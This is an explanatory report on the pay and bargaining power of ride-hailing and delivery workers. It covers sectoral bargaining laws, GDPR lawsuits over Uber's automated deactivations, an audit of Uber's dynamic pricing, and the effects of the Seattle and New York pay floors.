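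Illinois drivers have a particular reason to want a say over deactivation. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) cites city data showing that ride-hailing companies removed more than 30,000 drivers in Chicago and that fewer than 4 per cent were ever reinstated. In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, nearly half were. The Chicago total may include many drivers with expired documents or criminal convictions, who would have no grounds for return, so the low reinstatement rate doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

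Supporters of the laws disagree about whether they produce a negotiated agreement or a state standard. David Madland of the Center for American Progress, who supports sectoral bargaining, told Phenomenal World that the state only reviews and approves what the two sides negotiate. Ronnie Gonzalez, a leader of the Illinois campaign, said that there would be no contract between companies and unions, only standards that the union recommends and the state adopts. If Uber broke a state standard, a driver might have to wait for officials to enforce it, whereas a contract with a grievance procedure would let the union bring the case.

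### Employee status first: Uber drivers in Victoria

British Columbia changed its law in 2023 to treat platform workers as employees, and about 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then joined Local 1518 of the United Food and Commercial Workers. In April 2026 they won a contract, the first of its kind in North America, according to Phenomenal World.

The contract obliges Uber to pay a signing bonus and quarterly bonuses that depend on the number of rides, to raise some fees by 5 per cent a year and to provide $500 for health benefits. It also sets up a formal dispute procedure. These terms pass the first two tests, since they are new and Uber cannot drop them on its own. Whether they pass the third is harder to judge, because pay could still fall elsewhere and none of the reported terms covers how Uber allocates trips. If a driver's fees rise by 5 per cent but the share of her time spent on trips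 falls from 51 to 48 per cent, her hourly pay falls slightly.

The quarterly bonuses also resemble Uber's Quests, so the contract strengthens drivers' voice while making partial exit a little more expensive.

These drivers have employee status, but British Columbia's minimum pay for ride-hailing covers only the time they spend on a job. Their experience is good evidence that reclassification can lead to a contract with Uber. It is weaker evidence that the same plan would work in Massachusetts, because British Columbia changed the law before the drivers won their contract, and American campaigners have repeatedly failed to get such a change.

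### Agreements about the algorithm

Spanish unions have negotiated over platform software as well as pay. In December 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with CCOO and UGT, Spain's two largest union federations, covering couriers it employed directly. The agreement set pay at €8.50 an hour and limited the working day to nine hours. It required Just Eat to tell workers' representatives about the data and rules its software used to organise work, and to keep that software under human supervision. It also barred the company from using information such as sex or nationality in ways that would lead to discrimination, and assigned questions about the algorithm to a joint committee. Earlier that year, Spain had passed a law that presumed couriers to be employees and gave their representatives a right to some of the same information.

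These are real obligations, though the unions won the right to be told about changes and discuss them, but not to veto them. A committee member who learns that the software favours couriers with faster delivery times still has to persuade the company to change it, or find a breach of the agreement.

The hourly wage may restrain the algorithm more than the committee does. Uber's software can reduce a driver's income by offering lower fares or fewer trips. A Just Eat courier on €8.50 an hour earns the same in a quiet hour as in a busy one, so the company pays for idle time and has a reason to schedule no more couriers than it needs. The software can still affect a courier's income by giving her more or fewer hours, so the information about scheduling is probably the most useful part of the clause.

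A similar clause would be harder to write for Uber drivers in the United States, because each trip has its own price. The union could ask for the factors and their weights, but a driver couldn't tell from those whether a particular offer was fair. She would need to know what other drivers were offered and what each passenger paid. A published rate per mile and minute would be easier to enforce, since any driver could check it against a receipt.

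### The dispute over bargaining without employee status

The Teamsters, one of America's largest unions, opposed the Massachusetts measure. Their president, Sean O'Brien, said that workers either have an employer or they don't, and that there should be "no 'third way'". On this view, bargaining for contractors makes their status look legitimate. The companies' behaviour gives the argument some support. Uber and Lyft did not oppose the Massachusetts measure, both supported the California law, and Uber supported the one in Illinois. Uber has also told investors that having to treat drivers as employees would significantly raise its costs.

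Du and Pastreich reply that the fight over employment status has already failed, notably in California, where voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020 after the companies had spent more than $200 million promoting it. They also see no way to win it through the present federal government or Supreme Court, and would rather use state laws to build a large organisation now. Gonzalez goes further and says many drivers prefer to be contractors because of the flexibility. Survey answers on this vary a good deal depending on how the question describes employee benefits, according to Phenomenal World.

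None of the three laws declares drivers to be contractors, so a lawsuit over their status can continue. But all three exclude anyone who is an employee under federal labour law. If drivers won that status, they would leave the state system, and the unions would lose their arbitration rights and have to start again under federal rules. Unions that win good contracts may therefore become less keen to argue that drivers are employees.

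The size of the gains will matter more than the label. Nicole Moore, president of Rideshare Drivers United, estimates that California drivers take home about $6.20 an hour after expenses and unpaid waiting. A 30 per cent rise would bring that to $8.06, less than half of the state's $16.90 minimum wage. The estimate comes from a group that campaigns on low pay, but it is not absurd. Gridwise puts median gross pay at $21.92 per hour of driving. If drivers are idle for 40 per cent of their time, as they were in the Houston experiment, that is about $13 per hour online. A driver who covers 20 miles in that hour, at a cost of 35 cents a mile, keeps roughly $6, and one with a cheap hybrid keeps more.

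Supporters point to home care workers. Starting in the 1990s, SEIU persuaded several states to let these workers bargain with public authorities, although many remained contractors. Many on the West Coast had earned the minimum wage with no benefits, and their unions have since won, or are now pressing for, $25 an hour with health insurance and paid leave. But public money pays for much of home care, so a union could lobby legislators for the funds. Uber and Lyft have no such funder, and if they raise fares to meet a pay demand, some passengers will stop booking.

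Critics have also questioned whom the new unions speak for. The Massachusetts Fiscal Alliance argued that the ballot question would leave many drivers without a voice. Henry De Groot, a Boston driver who fully supported unions, told Fortune (2024) that it wasn't a fair deal. If about an eighth of Massachusetts drivers sign cards for a union, it can win the right to represent all of them without an election, unless a rival union forces one.

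California shows how hard that can be. Rideshare Drivers United, which has more than 20,000 members, complained in *RECOGNITION UNDER AB 1340 IS ONE STEP* (2026) that the law kept it off the ballot. The law requires a union to have experience negotiating and administering contracts, which a group of app drivers could hardly have gained while they had no right to bargain. The group could qualify only by joining an established union, and SEIU had claimed exclusive rights within the main American union federation to organise these drivers. Once SEIU's group had shown 30 per cent support, any rival had 30 days to match it.

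This is a fair complaint about the choice of union but a less persuasive argument against recognition. Many drivers leave after a few months, so a union would find it hard to collect cards from most of them. Massachusetts drivers can also reject a contract, but those who do fewer than 100 trips in a quarter cannot vote, even though the result will set their pay.

Low thresholds are more dangerous when a company can choose its own negotiating partner. In 2020 an association of Italian delivery platforms signed an agreement with UGL, a union with few courier members, that kept couriers self-employed and based their minimum pay on delivery time. The larger unions rejected it, and in 2021 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo for imposing it on riders. Some American organisers similarly regard the Independent Drivers Guild, which the Machinists' union set up in New York in 2016, as close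 to Uber. The Massachusetts law excludes any organisation that a company created, finances or controls, but it does not protect drivers from an independent union that bargains badly.

### What driverless taxis do to bargaining power

Robotaxis give passengers a way to travel during a drivers' strike. Waymo, the largest American operator, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week across six metropolitan areas. The data company YipitData estimated that by April 2025 Waymo took 27 per cent of ride-hailing spending within its San Francisco service area, ahead of Lyft.

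How much robotaxis weaken a drivers' strike depends on how many spare cars there are. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 trips an hour, half the drivers strike and the rest are too busy to take more passengers. Without robotaxis, the strike stops 500 trips an hour. If robotaxis normally carry 100 trips an hour and have room for 30 more, it stops 420. If they normally carry 500 and have room for 150 more, it stops 100, which is four-fifths fewer than without robotaxis, even though drivers normally still do half the work.

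A strike's leverage also depends on which company sells the ride. In San Francisco, passengers book Waymo through its own app, so a strike against Uber sends customers to a rival, and Uber may settle sooner to get them back. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which keeps those bookings during a strike. Strikes there should lose force as Waymo's fleet grows, though no large strike has yet tested this.

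The Massachusetts union has so far influenced robotaxis more through politics than it could have by striking. Its executive director, Autumn Weintraub, told Phenomenal World that an industry-backed bill to regulate driverless cars would have passed in 2026 if drivers had not organised. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, summarises a *Boston Globe* report that the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless ride-hailing after meeting labour leaders, including the drivers' union. Other unions took part, so the drivers don't deserve all the credit, but 70,000 workers are a sizeable group of voters even if few would join a strike.

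The union also wants its contract to limit driverless taxis, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract* (2026). Such a clause could stop Uber and Lyft from replacing drivers on their own apps, but it would not bind Waymo, which isn't part of the negotiations. If the state later let Waymo operate, Uber and Lyft could lose rides to a driverless fleet they had promised not to match, and their drivers would lose work too.

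## What can workers do with the data platforms hold on them?

Drivers can't judge Uber's offers without knowing what other drivers are offered and what passengers pay, and the app shows them very little of this. But in Europe, data protection law entitles each driver to a copy of their own records. Campaigners have spent several years collecting these copies and suing for what Uber withheld.

### Access and automated decisions

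The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since 2018, and Britain kept most of it after leaving. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them by making a subject access request. Article 20 lets them receive, in a machine-readable format, the data they have supplied.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 15 also entitles people who face these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

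A driver whom the software suspends without anyone at the company reviewing her case can therefore use both articles. If an employee with the power to overrule the software weighs the evidence first, the driver can still ask for her data, but Article 22 does not apply, and lawyers disagree about whether the company owes her an explanation.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam because both companies control European drivers' data from the Netherlands. James Farrar, who founded Worker Info Exchange, also won the 2021 Supreme Court case over the status of Uber's British drivers.

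In 2021 the district court partly sided with the drivers. It ordered Uber to hand over data it had used to suspend two drivers for alleged fraud, according to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*, but did not accept that the suspensions had happened without human input. It also ordered Uber to reveal ratings for individual trips and classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, as ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* announced. The claimants objected that drivers had to show that software had made a decision about them before they could demand transparency, Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported. This is hard to show for a driver who knows only that the app has stopped working.

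On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favour of the drivers in three cases. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* lists the claimants as four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, six who wanted their data from Uber and three who wanted theirs from Ola. The Uber drivers asked how the company matched drivers with passengers, set upfront fares and calculated average ratings. The Ola drivers asked about its fraud probability score, earnings profiles and ride allocation.

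In the deactivation case, Uber said its software had flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules and that two employees had then checked the result. The court thought the checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The employees worked in Kraków, Uber had not shown what qualified them, and the drivers had no chance to be heard. Three of the four drivers won. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

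The fourth driver also lost the claim to an explanation, because the court held that companies owe one only for decisions that software takes alone. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the rulings, points out that the law's wording allows a broader reading, which Austria's data regulator adopted in 2020. He prefers it because software can strongly influence a decision even when an employee has the final say. On the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds a competent reviewer avoids both the ban on fully automated decisions and the duty to explain. A driver may still be better off, because she gets a hearing before she loses her account, but she may never learn what made the software suspect her.

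Uber can't easily add human review to fares, since an employee would have to look at every trip. The court noted that the pricing system applies to every passenger and, taken as a whole, "affects the drivers to a considerable extent". It therefore required the companies to disclose the factors behind such decisions and their weights "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that trade secrets could justify withholding only some of the information.

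Uber had answered the six drivers' requests with a PDF describing their data in general terms. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that case, says the court gave Uber a month to improve its response and ruled that a PDF is not machine-readable.

In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to explain its deactivation of two drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more information about its employees' review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and nothing about the automated part of the decision. It owed the drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to cap the penalty, but a full year would come to only about €1.5 million, which a large company might well pay to keep its fraud checks secret. Uber maintains that people made these decisions,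 and says the appeal rulings concern a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### Fines and a claim for 241,000 drivers

Regulators have imposed much larger penalties. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained about Uber to France's data regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly because drivers could not easily find the in-app form for requesting their data. It fined Uber another €290 million in 2024 for transferring drivers' data outside the EU and €825 million in August 2026 for automated deactivations, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

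The latest fine concerns the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example by taking long detours, and the regulator says it also removed some permanently for low ratings. Uber is appealing. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions were usually brief, that software never made a permanent deactivation alone, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers who lost a few days' income while suspended for suspected fraud.

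The regulator says Uber has since stopped deactivating drivers this way, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). This changes the terms of the work, and the change is binding while Article 22 stands, though the European Commission has proposed loosening that article. The cause of the change is unclear, because the conduct that the regulator punished ended in 2022, before the appeal rulings and these three fines. The complaint and the lawsuits may have prompted it, or Uber may have had its own reasons. The drivers receive none of the money from the fines.

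In September 2026 WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed a collective claim in Amsterdam that goes beyond deactivation. It covers everyone who has driven for Uber in seven countries, including Britain, since December 2020, about 241,000 people according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The claim asks the court to stop Uber from setting pay and allocating trips by software alone, to make it destroy the personal data used in those systems and to award compensation. Uber rejects the allegations and again denies basing fares on a driver's behaviour. A central issue is whether any exception in Article 22 covers automated fares, for example because Uber needs them to carry out its contract with drivers. WIE International says none does.

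WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the claim, reports preliminary loss estimates by the consultancy Oxera, based on drivers' access requests. In the British data, 67 per cent of drivers lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The averages appear to cover only the drivers who lost income, and they don't establish whether the system lowered drivers' pay overall.

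### What 258 drivers' records showed

The Amsterdam cases were attempts to make Uber explain its software. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied the software's effects, using records that Uber had already sent to British drivers. This is the Oxford audit that the Trades Union Congress has publicised.

Each driver authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber, which typically replied with 40 to 45 files. The files had no trip numbers, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They removed names and other identifying details before pooling the records, which covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers attended a session that helped determine what to measure.

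The files included what passengers had paid. Uber had stopped showing drivers this figure in February 2023, when it introduced dynamic pricing, its British name for algorithmic pay, in London. For the year before that, the fare field no longer matched what passengers paid, so the audit can't measure Uber's share in those months. The 25 per cent in the table is the fixed commission Uber charged until early 2022.

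| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median trip | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's revenue per hour on a job, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs. Hours on a job include the drive to the passenger. Logged-in hours also include waiting, which a British employment tribunal said should count as working time.

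Most of the fall in drivers' hourly pay came from more time spent waiting for jobs. Dividing pay per logged-in hour by pay per hour on a job gives a rough measure of the share of their time drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60 to 53 per cent. If that share had stayed the same, hourly pay would have dropped by about 3 per cent instead of 14. The 3 per cent is uncertain because the researchers adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually shows higher inflation than Britain's main measure.

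Uber has said that its take rate "remained stable for many years" and that reports of cuts as high as 47 per cent don't hold when averaged over a week. The mean in the table supports the first point, but Uber can collect more money at the same average rate by taking a higher percentage of expensive fares. If it takes 15 per cent of a £10 fare and 35 per cent of a £40 fare, the two rates average 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31 per cent. The audit found that Uber did take a higher percentage of more expensive fares, sometimes over half, and on other trips paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) says that Uber's commission rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, but this is true only of the median.

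Uber's revenue per hour after paying drivers was 38 per cent higher in 2023 and 2024 than between 2020 and early 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, inflation would explain a good part of the rise. The measure also does not subtract Uber's other costs, such as staff.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. The drivers who earned more accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, whereas in Kala's American study the choosiest drivers lost the least. The difference among the British drivers is small and isn't a good reason to accept more offers.

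Binns and colleagues also say that pay became less predictable, but this is their weakest finding. They trained models on one year's trips to predict pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day, then tested them on later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers take this as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value.

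However, a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data. Pay can't have changed completely if models that old still predicted it well. The −54 may reflect an anomaly in the 2022 records, since Uber changed how it recorded fares that year. A model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 about as well as earlier models had predicted the years after their training data, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern.

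The audit covered 258 volunteers from about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. Worker Info Exchange received their data between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pricing had begun, so drivers whose pay had dropped had more reason to sign up. The sample may also have missed people who had already quit over low pay. It was also younger, with 58 per cent under 40, compared with 32 per cent of London's private hire drivers.

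The audit has no comparison group either. Demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time as the pricing, and drivers at the session blamed the longer waits on a recruitment drive. This may be why the audit found higher passenger fares and longer waits, while Kala's American study, which had a comparison group, found lower fares and shorter waits. The evidence that Uber's share varies is firmer, because under a fixed commission Uber could not take half of one fare and lose money on the next.

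### Tools that workers run themselves

Few American workers have a comparable right to their data, so organisers there have asked workers to contribute what their apps show them. The Shipt Calculator, built with worker groups, collected screenshots of pay records from shoppers on the grocery app Shipt after the company changed its pay formula in 2020, and let them see how their pay compared. Binns and colleagues, who borrowed ideas from the calculator, say that the new formula, like Uber's, affected workers' pay inconsistently, a pattern that shoppers could not have found from their own receipts alone.

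FairFare does something similar for ride-hailing. Its developers worked with a labour organisation and gathered more than 76,000 trips from 45 American drivers over 18 months to estimate the take rate, the share of fares the company keeps. Because the data cover many trips (about 1,700 per driver) but few drivers, they can show how that share varies between trips much better than what a typical driver earns.

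*Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for workers on several platforms. Workers upload their income and expenses, see their own trends and those of other users, and post accounts of their experiences. Sixteen workers from three platforms tried it for seven days. They found it useful for planning their work and supporting one another, and said they would share data to influence policy on pay and safety. A group that small can't audit a platform's pay, and an app that relies on workers typing in their earnings has to be useful to them long before it has enough data for them to use in bargaining.

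On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Since the late 2000s, workers have used Turkopticon, a browser add-on, to rate requesters on how fairly, promptly and generously they pay and how well they communicate. Other workers see the ratings while they choose tasks.

*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) tested whether the ratings mattered. A worker who did not know the ratings earned about 40 per cent more per hour from well-rated requesters than from badly rated ones. When the researchers posted tasks under requester accounts with different reputations, those with good ratings attracted workers about twice as fast. Ratings make exit more effective in a market where workers otherwise respond very weakly to pay. But they put pressure on requesters, not on Amazon, which still decides whether a requester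 may refuse to pay.

### From evidence to terms

The clearest gain that the tools deserve some credit for is a Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-75. Binns and colleagues say that one of the tools, FairFare, influenced it, and organisers told FairFare's developers the same. The law requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers a trip's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. Uber's upfront offers already show most of this, so the law partly serves to stop Uber from withdrawing the information, and it does not raise what any trip pays.

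Around the end of 2024, while Worker Info Exchange was collecting the drivers' data, Uber voluntarily began showing drivers in Britain its average take rate for each week. There is no evidence that the data requests caused this. Uber subtracts passenger promotions and third-party fees from its share, so its figure can be lower than the audit's. A weekly average also doesn't show on which trips Uber took half the fare. No law obliges Uber to keep publishing the figure.

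The audit has not changed anyone's pay so far either. The Trades Union Congress, which cited it, wants a ban on dynamic pay, as Partington (2026) reported in *The Guardian*, and Worker Info Exchange has used it to ask British cities to publish better data on ride-hailing. In New York, the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich analysed data from Uber's and Lyft's own apps instead of relying on volunteers. They proposed a minimum pay standard, which the city adopted, as Hsieh and colleagues recount. A city that licenses the companies can require them to provide such records in order to operate, and can then set the pay itself.

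## Do legal pay floors raise what gig workers earn?

A pay floor is a legal minimum that applies whatever a platform's software would otherwise offer. New York City and Seattle each introduced one for delivery couriers in the winter of 2023–24, and both made the apps pay more for the work. Couriers' recorded hourly earnings in New York have since more than doubled, while regular couriers in Seattle were soon making about the same each month as before. Much of the difference depends on who pays for waiting time and who decides how many couriers may log in and wait.

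### Two kinds of floor

Seattle's law took effect on 13 January 2024 and sets a minimum payment for each task. The app must pay 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile from when a courier accepts an order until the drop-off, or $5 if that is more. A 20-minute, four-mile delivery pays at least $11.76. Tips and bonuses don't count towards the minimum. The rates for 2026 are 47 cents a minute and 80 cents a mile, with a minimum of $5.34, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance*. The city set the per-minute rate above its ordinary minimum wage to make up for unpaid waiting, but an app pays nothing extra if the wait gets longer.

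New York's rule covers waiting time more directly. The city began enforcing it for restaurant deliveries in December 2023, at $17.96 an hour before tips, and the rate is now $22.13. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives apps two ways to comply. Under the standard method, an app must pay each courier at least the hourly rate for time spent on trips, and its total pay to all couriers must cover the hourly rate for all their logged-in time, including waiting.

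Under the alternative method, the app pays only for trip time, but at a higher rate. The department divides the hourly rate by 60 per cent, the average utilisation at Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub between January 2021 and June 2022:

$17.96 / 0.60 = $29.93 per hour of trip time

Since April 2024, an app has been able to use this method only when its utilisation is above 53 per cent, with two exceptions allowed a year. The companies had asked the city to assume a utilisation of about 87 per cent by leaving out much of couriers' waiting time. The department calculated that this assumption would leave couriers with $13.52 an hour after expenses in 2025.

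Suppose an app's couriers spend 1,000 hours on trips and another 1,000 waiting. Under the standard method, the app owes them $35,920. If it delivers the same orders with only 250 hours of waiting, it owes $22,450. In Seattle it would owe the same amount in both cases, so it would have little reason there to limit how many couriers are waiting.

An app can cut waiting time by refusing to let some couriers log in. Drivers and couriers call this a lockout. New York's officials anticipated it. Uber Eats and DoorDash had suggested that an app below the 53 per cent threshold be required to stop admitting new couriers. The department declined, but noted that apps "may choose to self-impose restrictions on platform access". Seattle's law gives couriers a right of access to the platform, which makes lockouts much harder to justify.

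### Seattle: more per delivery, the same per month

An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied the Seattle law with records from Gridwise, an app that couriers link to their delivery accounts to track their earnings. The records run from August 2023 to July 2024, about half a year on each side of the change. The study mainly compares 377 regular couriers who had worked mostly in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. The two groups' earnings had moved similarly before the law, so a gap that opened afterwards is a fair measure of its effect.

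Average base pay for a delivery in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52, while it barely changed in the rest of the state. Regular couriers' base pay rose by only $4.09 per delivery, because about half their work was in suburbs that the law doesn't cover. Their tips fell by $1.51 per delivery. Including the top-up payments that apps make when a trip takes longer than planned, their total pay per delivery rose by $3.56, or about a third.

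Couriers who kept working also completed about 26 per cent fewer deliveries a month, with most of the fall coming after the first month. Their monthly earnings rose at first, then returned to their old level of about $1,070. KUOW's *Seattle’s gig worker law was supposed to boost pay* describes the same sequence from the couriers' side, with pay improving until orders dropped.

An and colleagues find no sign that couriers worked shorter hours, which would have made earning the same from fewer deliveries a gain, though their estimates of hours are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, whose records show the gaps between orders, regular couriers' utilisation fell by 11 percentage points and their average wait grew by about five minutes. They also drove at least a quarter of a mile further to the next pick-up, at their own expense.

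Occasional couriers, who did about six deliveries a month, did not lose deliveries. Their monthly earnings rose by roughly 30 per cent from a base of around $60, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. Small gains for thousands of occasional couriers could add up to a fair amount of money, but Gridwise's users are a poor sample for detecting them because people who install an earnings tracker tend to work a lot.

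### How free entry uses up a pay rise

An and colleagues attribute the missing gain to free entry, which can erode pay rises in ride-hailing too. Suppose customers in a city place 1,200 orders an hour, the app pays $10 for each, and 1,000 couriers are online. Each courier makes 1.2 deliveries an hour and earns $12, about what they could earn elsewhere. A new floor raises pay to $14 a delivery, and higher fees cut orders by a tenth, to 1,080.

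| | Couriers online | Orders per hour | Deliveries per courier | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floor | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.20 | $12.00 |
| Just after it | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1.08 | $15.12 |
| After free entry | 1,260 | 1,080 | 0.86 | $12.00 |
| If the app admits only 800 | 800 | 1,080 | 1.35 | $18.90 |

At $15.12 an hour, delivery pays better than the alternatives, so more people log in until 1,260 couriers are online and hourly pay is back at $12. If a delivery takes 25 minutes, utilisation has by then fallen from 50 to 36 per cent. The apps pay out $15,120 an hour in each of the last three rows, up from $12,000, so the floor transfers money to couriers as a group, but whether individual couriers earn more per hour depends on how many people share it.

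Limiting entry is not enough if customers are very sensitive to price. In the example, if orders fell below about 857 an hour, the original 1,000 couriers would earn less than $12 even if no new couriers joined.

The evidence for free entry in Seattle is good but indirect. Newcomers' deliveries grew at nearly the same pace there as in the rest of the state, even though Seattle had less work available. Within three months newcomers were doing more than half of the city's deliveries, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still did twice as many as newcomers. An and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of free entry from that of the fall in orders. They cite earlier research by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle on Uber, in which higher rates per trip attracted more drivers and lengthened the waits between trips until hourly pay returned to its earlier level.

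### The city's own figures for Seattle

Seattle officials report more favorable results. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses records that the five largest companies must file, covering 92,801 workers between January 2024 and June 2025. After vehicle and other costs, couriers earned an average of $15.98 per hour online, or $19.98 with tips and bonuses. The office compares the $15.98 with an outside estimate, by Ken Jacobs of the University of California, Berkeley, that put earnings before the law as low as $3.17.

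The companies did not have to file anything for the months before the law, so the office can't compare like for like with that period and makes no causal claim. It found that orders grew 3.2 per cent from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. Orders had already dropped in the weeks after the law took effect, so this growth is partly a recovery and doesn't contradict An and colleagues.

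The city's records contain some support for free entry. The number of worker accounts active in a typical week rose by 12.9 per cent over the same year, four times as fast as orders, so the average account completed about 9 per cent fewer orders. Pay per hour online still rose by 4.2 per cent after inflation, which suggests that couriers kept some of the later gains.

Pay before tips ranged from $12.09 an hour at one company to $25.37 at another. The best-paying company mostly offers shifts that are booked in advance, so it decides how many people are working at any time, and workers spend little time waiting for orders.

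DoorDash disputes the city's account. It told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that its couriers there earned over 20 per cent less per hour in 2024 than in 2023. The company opposes the law and its figure covers only its own app, but it has the earlier records that the city lacks. The city objects that Gridwise's users are a small, self-selected share of couriers, which is a fair objection to treating them as representative of the whole workforce. But a study with a comparison group is better evidence of what the law did to regular couriers in its first six months than a complete count that starts on the day the law took effect.

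### What happened in New York

Delivery workers' hourly earnings in New York, including tips, rose from $10.48 in December 2023 to $27.32 by July 2026, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026). Weekly orders rose by 700,000 to 3.3 million. The department calculates these figures from monthly reports that the apps must send it.

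The most useful second opinion comes from a critic, Chamber of Progress, whose *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026) analyses the same city data over a longer period. Uber, DoorDash, Grubhub and Instacart all support the group, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Tech Industry Group*.

| New York restaurant delivery | Early 2022 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings, including tips | $13.40 | $24.03 |
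| Tips per hour | $6.32 | $2.99 |
| Weekly deliveries | 2.51 million | 3.27 million |
| Average customer fee per delivery | $4.05 | $6.98 |

Couriers spent 66 per cent less time waiting for orders and made 58 per cent more deliveries an hour. The apps thus offset part of the raise by using couriers' time better, and customers paid part of it through higher fees. Restaurants also contributed, as merchant fees rose by 11 per cent to $5.70 a delivery, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Restaurant Delivery App Data Q4 2024*.

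The recorded rise in hourly earnings is probably larger than the real one, partly because the data count an hour logged in to two apps as two hours. A courier who makes $20 in that hour appears to earn $10 an hour. If a lockout leaves her with one app and she still makes $20, her recorded pay doubles. The department found that in late 2021 couriers were on two or more apps for 17.7 per cent of their time, which inflated recorded hours by about 18 per cent. Correcting the 2023 figure for this double counting would raise it from $10.48 to about $12.37. Even if no courier used two apps any more, earnings would still have more than doubled from that level.

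The other distortion is harder to measure because the records leave out the time couriers spend waiting for permission to log in. A courier who sets aside eight hours, gets access for six and earns $27.32 in each of those makes $20.49 per hour set aside. The loss is small if she can go home or do something else in the meantime, but significant if she has to stay near the restaurants and keep checking her phone.

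New York also has no comparison group like the one in the Seattle study. Delivery might have grown anyway, and changes in immigration enforcement may have reduced the number of couriers. But Streetsblog USA (2024) reported that earnings with tips were 64 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2024 than a year before. That rise is far larger than inflation and appeared soon after enforcement of the pay floor began, so the floor is the only plausible cause of most of it.

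### The tip that moved

Uber Eats and DoorDash stopped letting New York customers tip when placing an order in the week that enforcement of the pay floor began. Customers could then tip only after checkout, through separate screens that were easy to miss. Within a week, the average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 a delivery, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. By mid-2025 it was $0.76, while apps that still offered a tip at checkout averaged $2.17.

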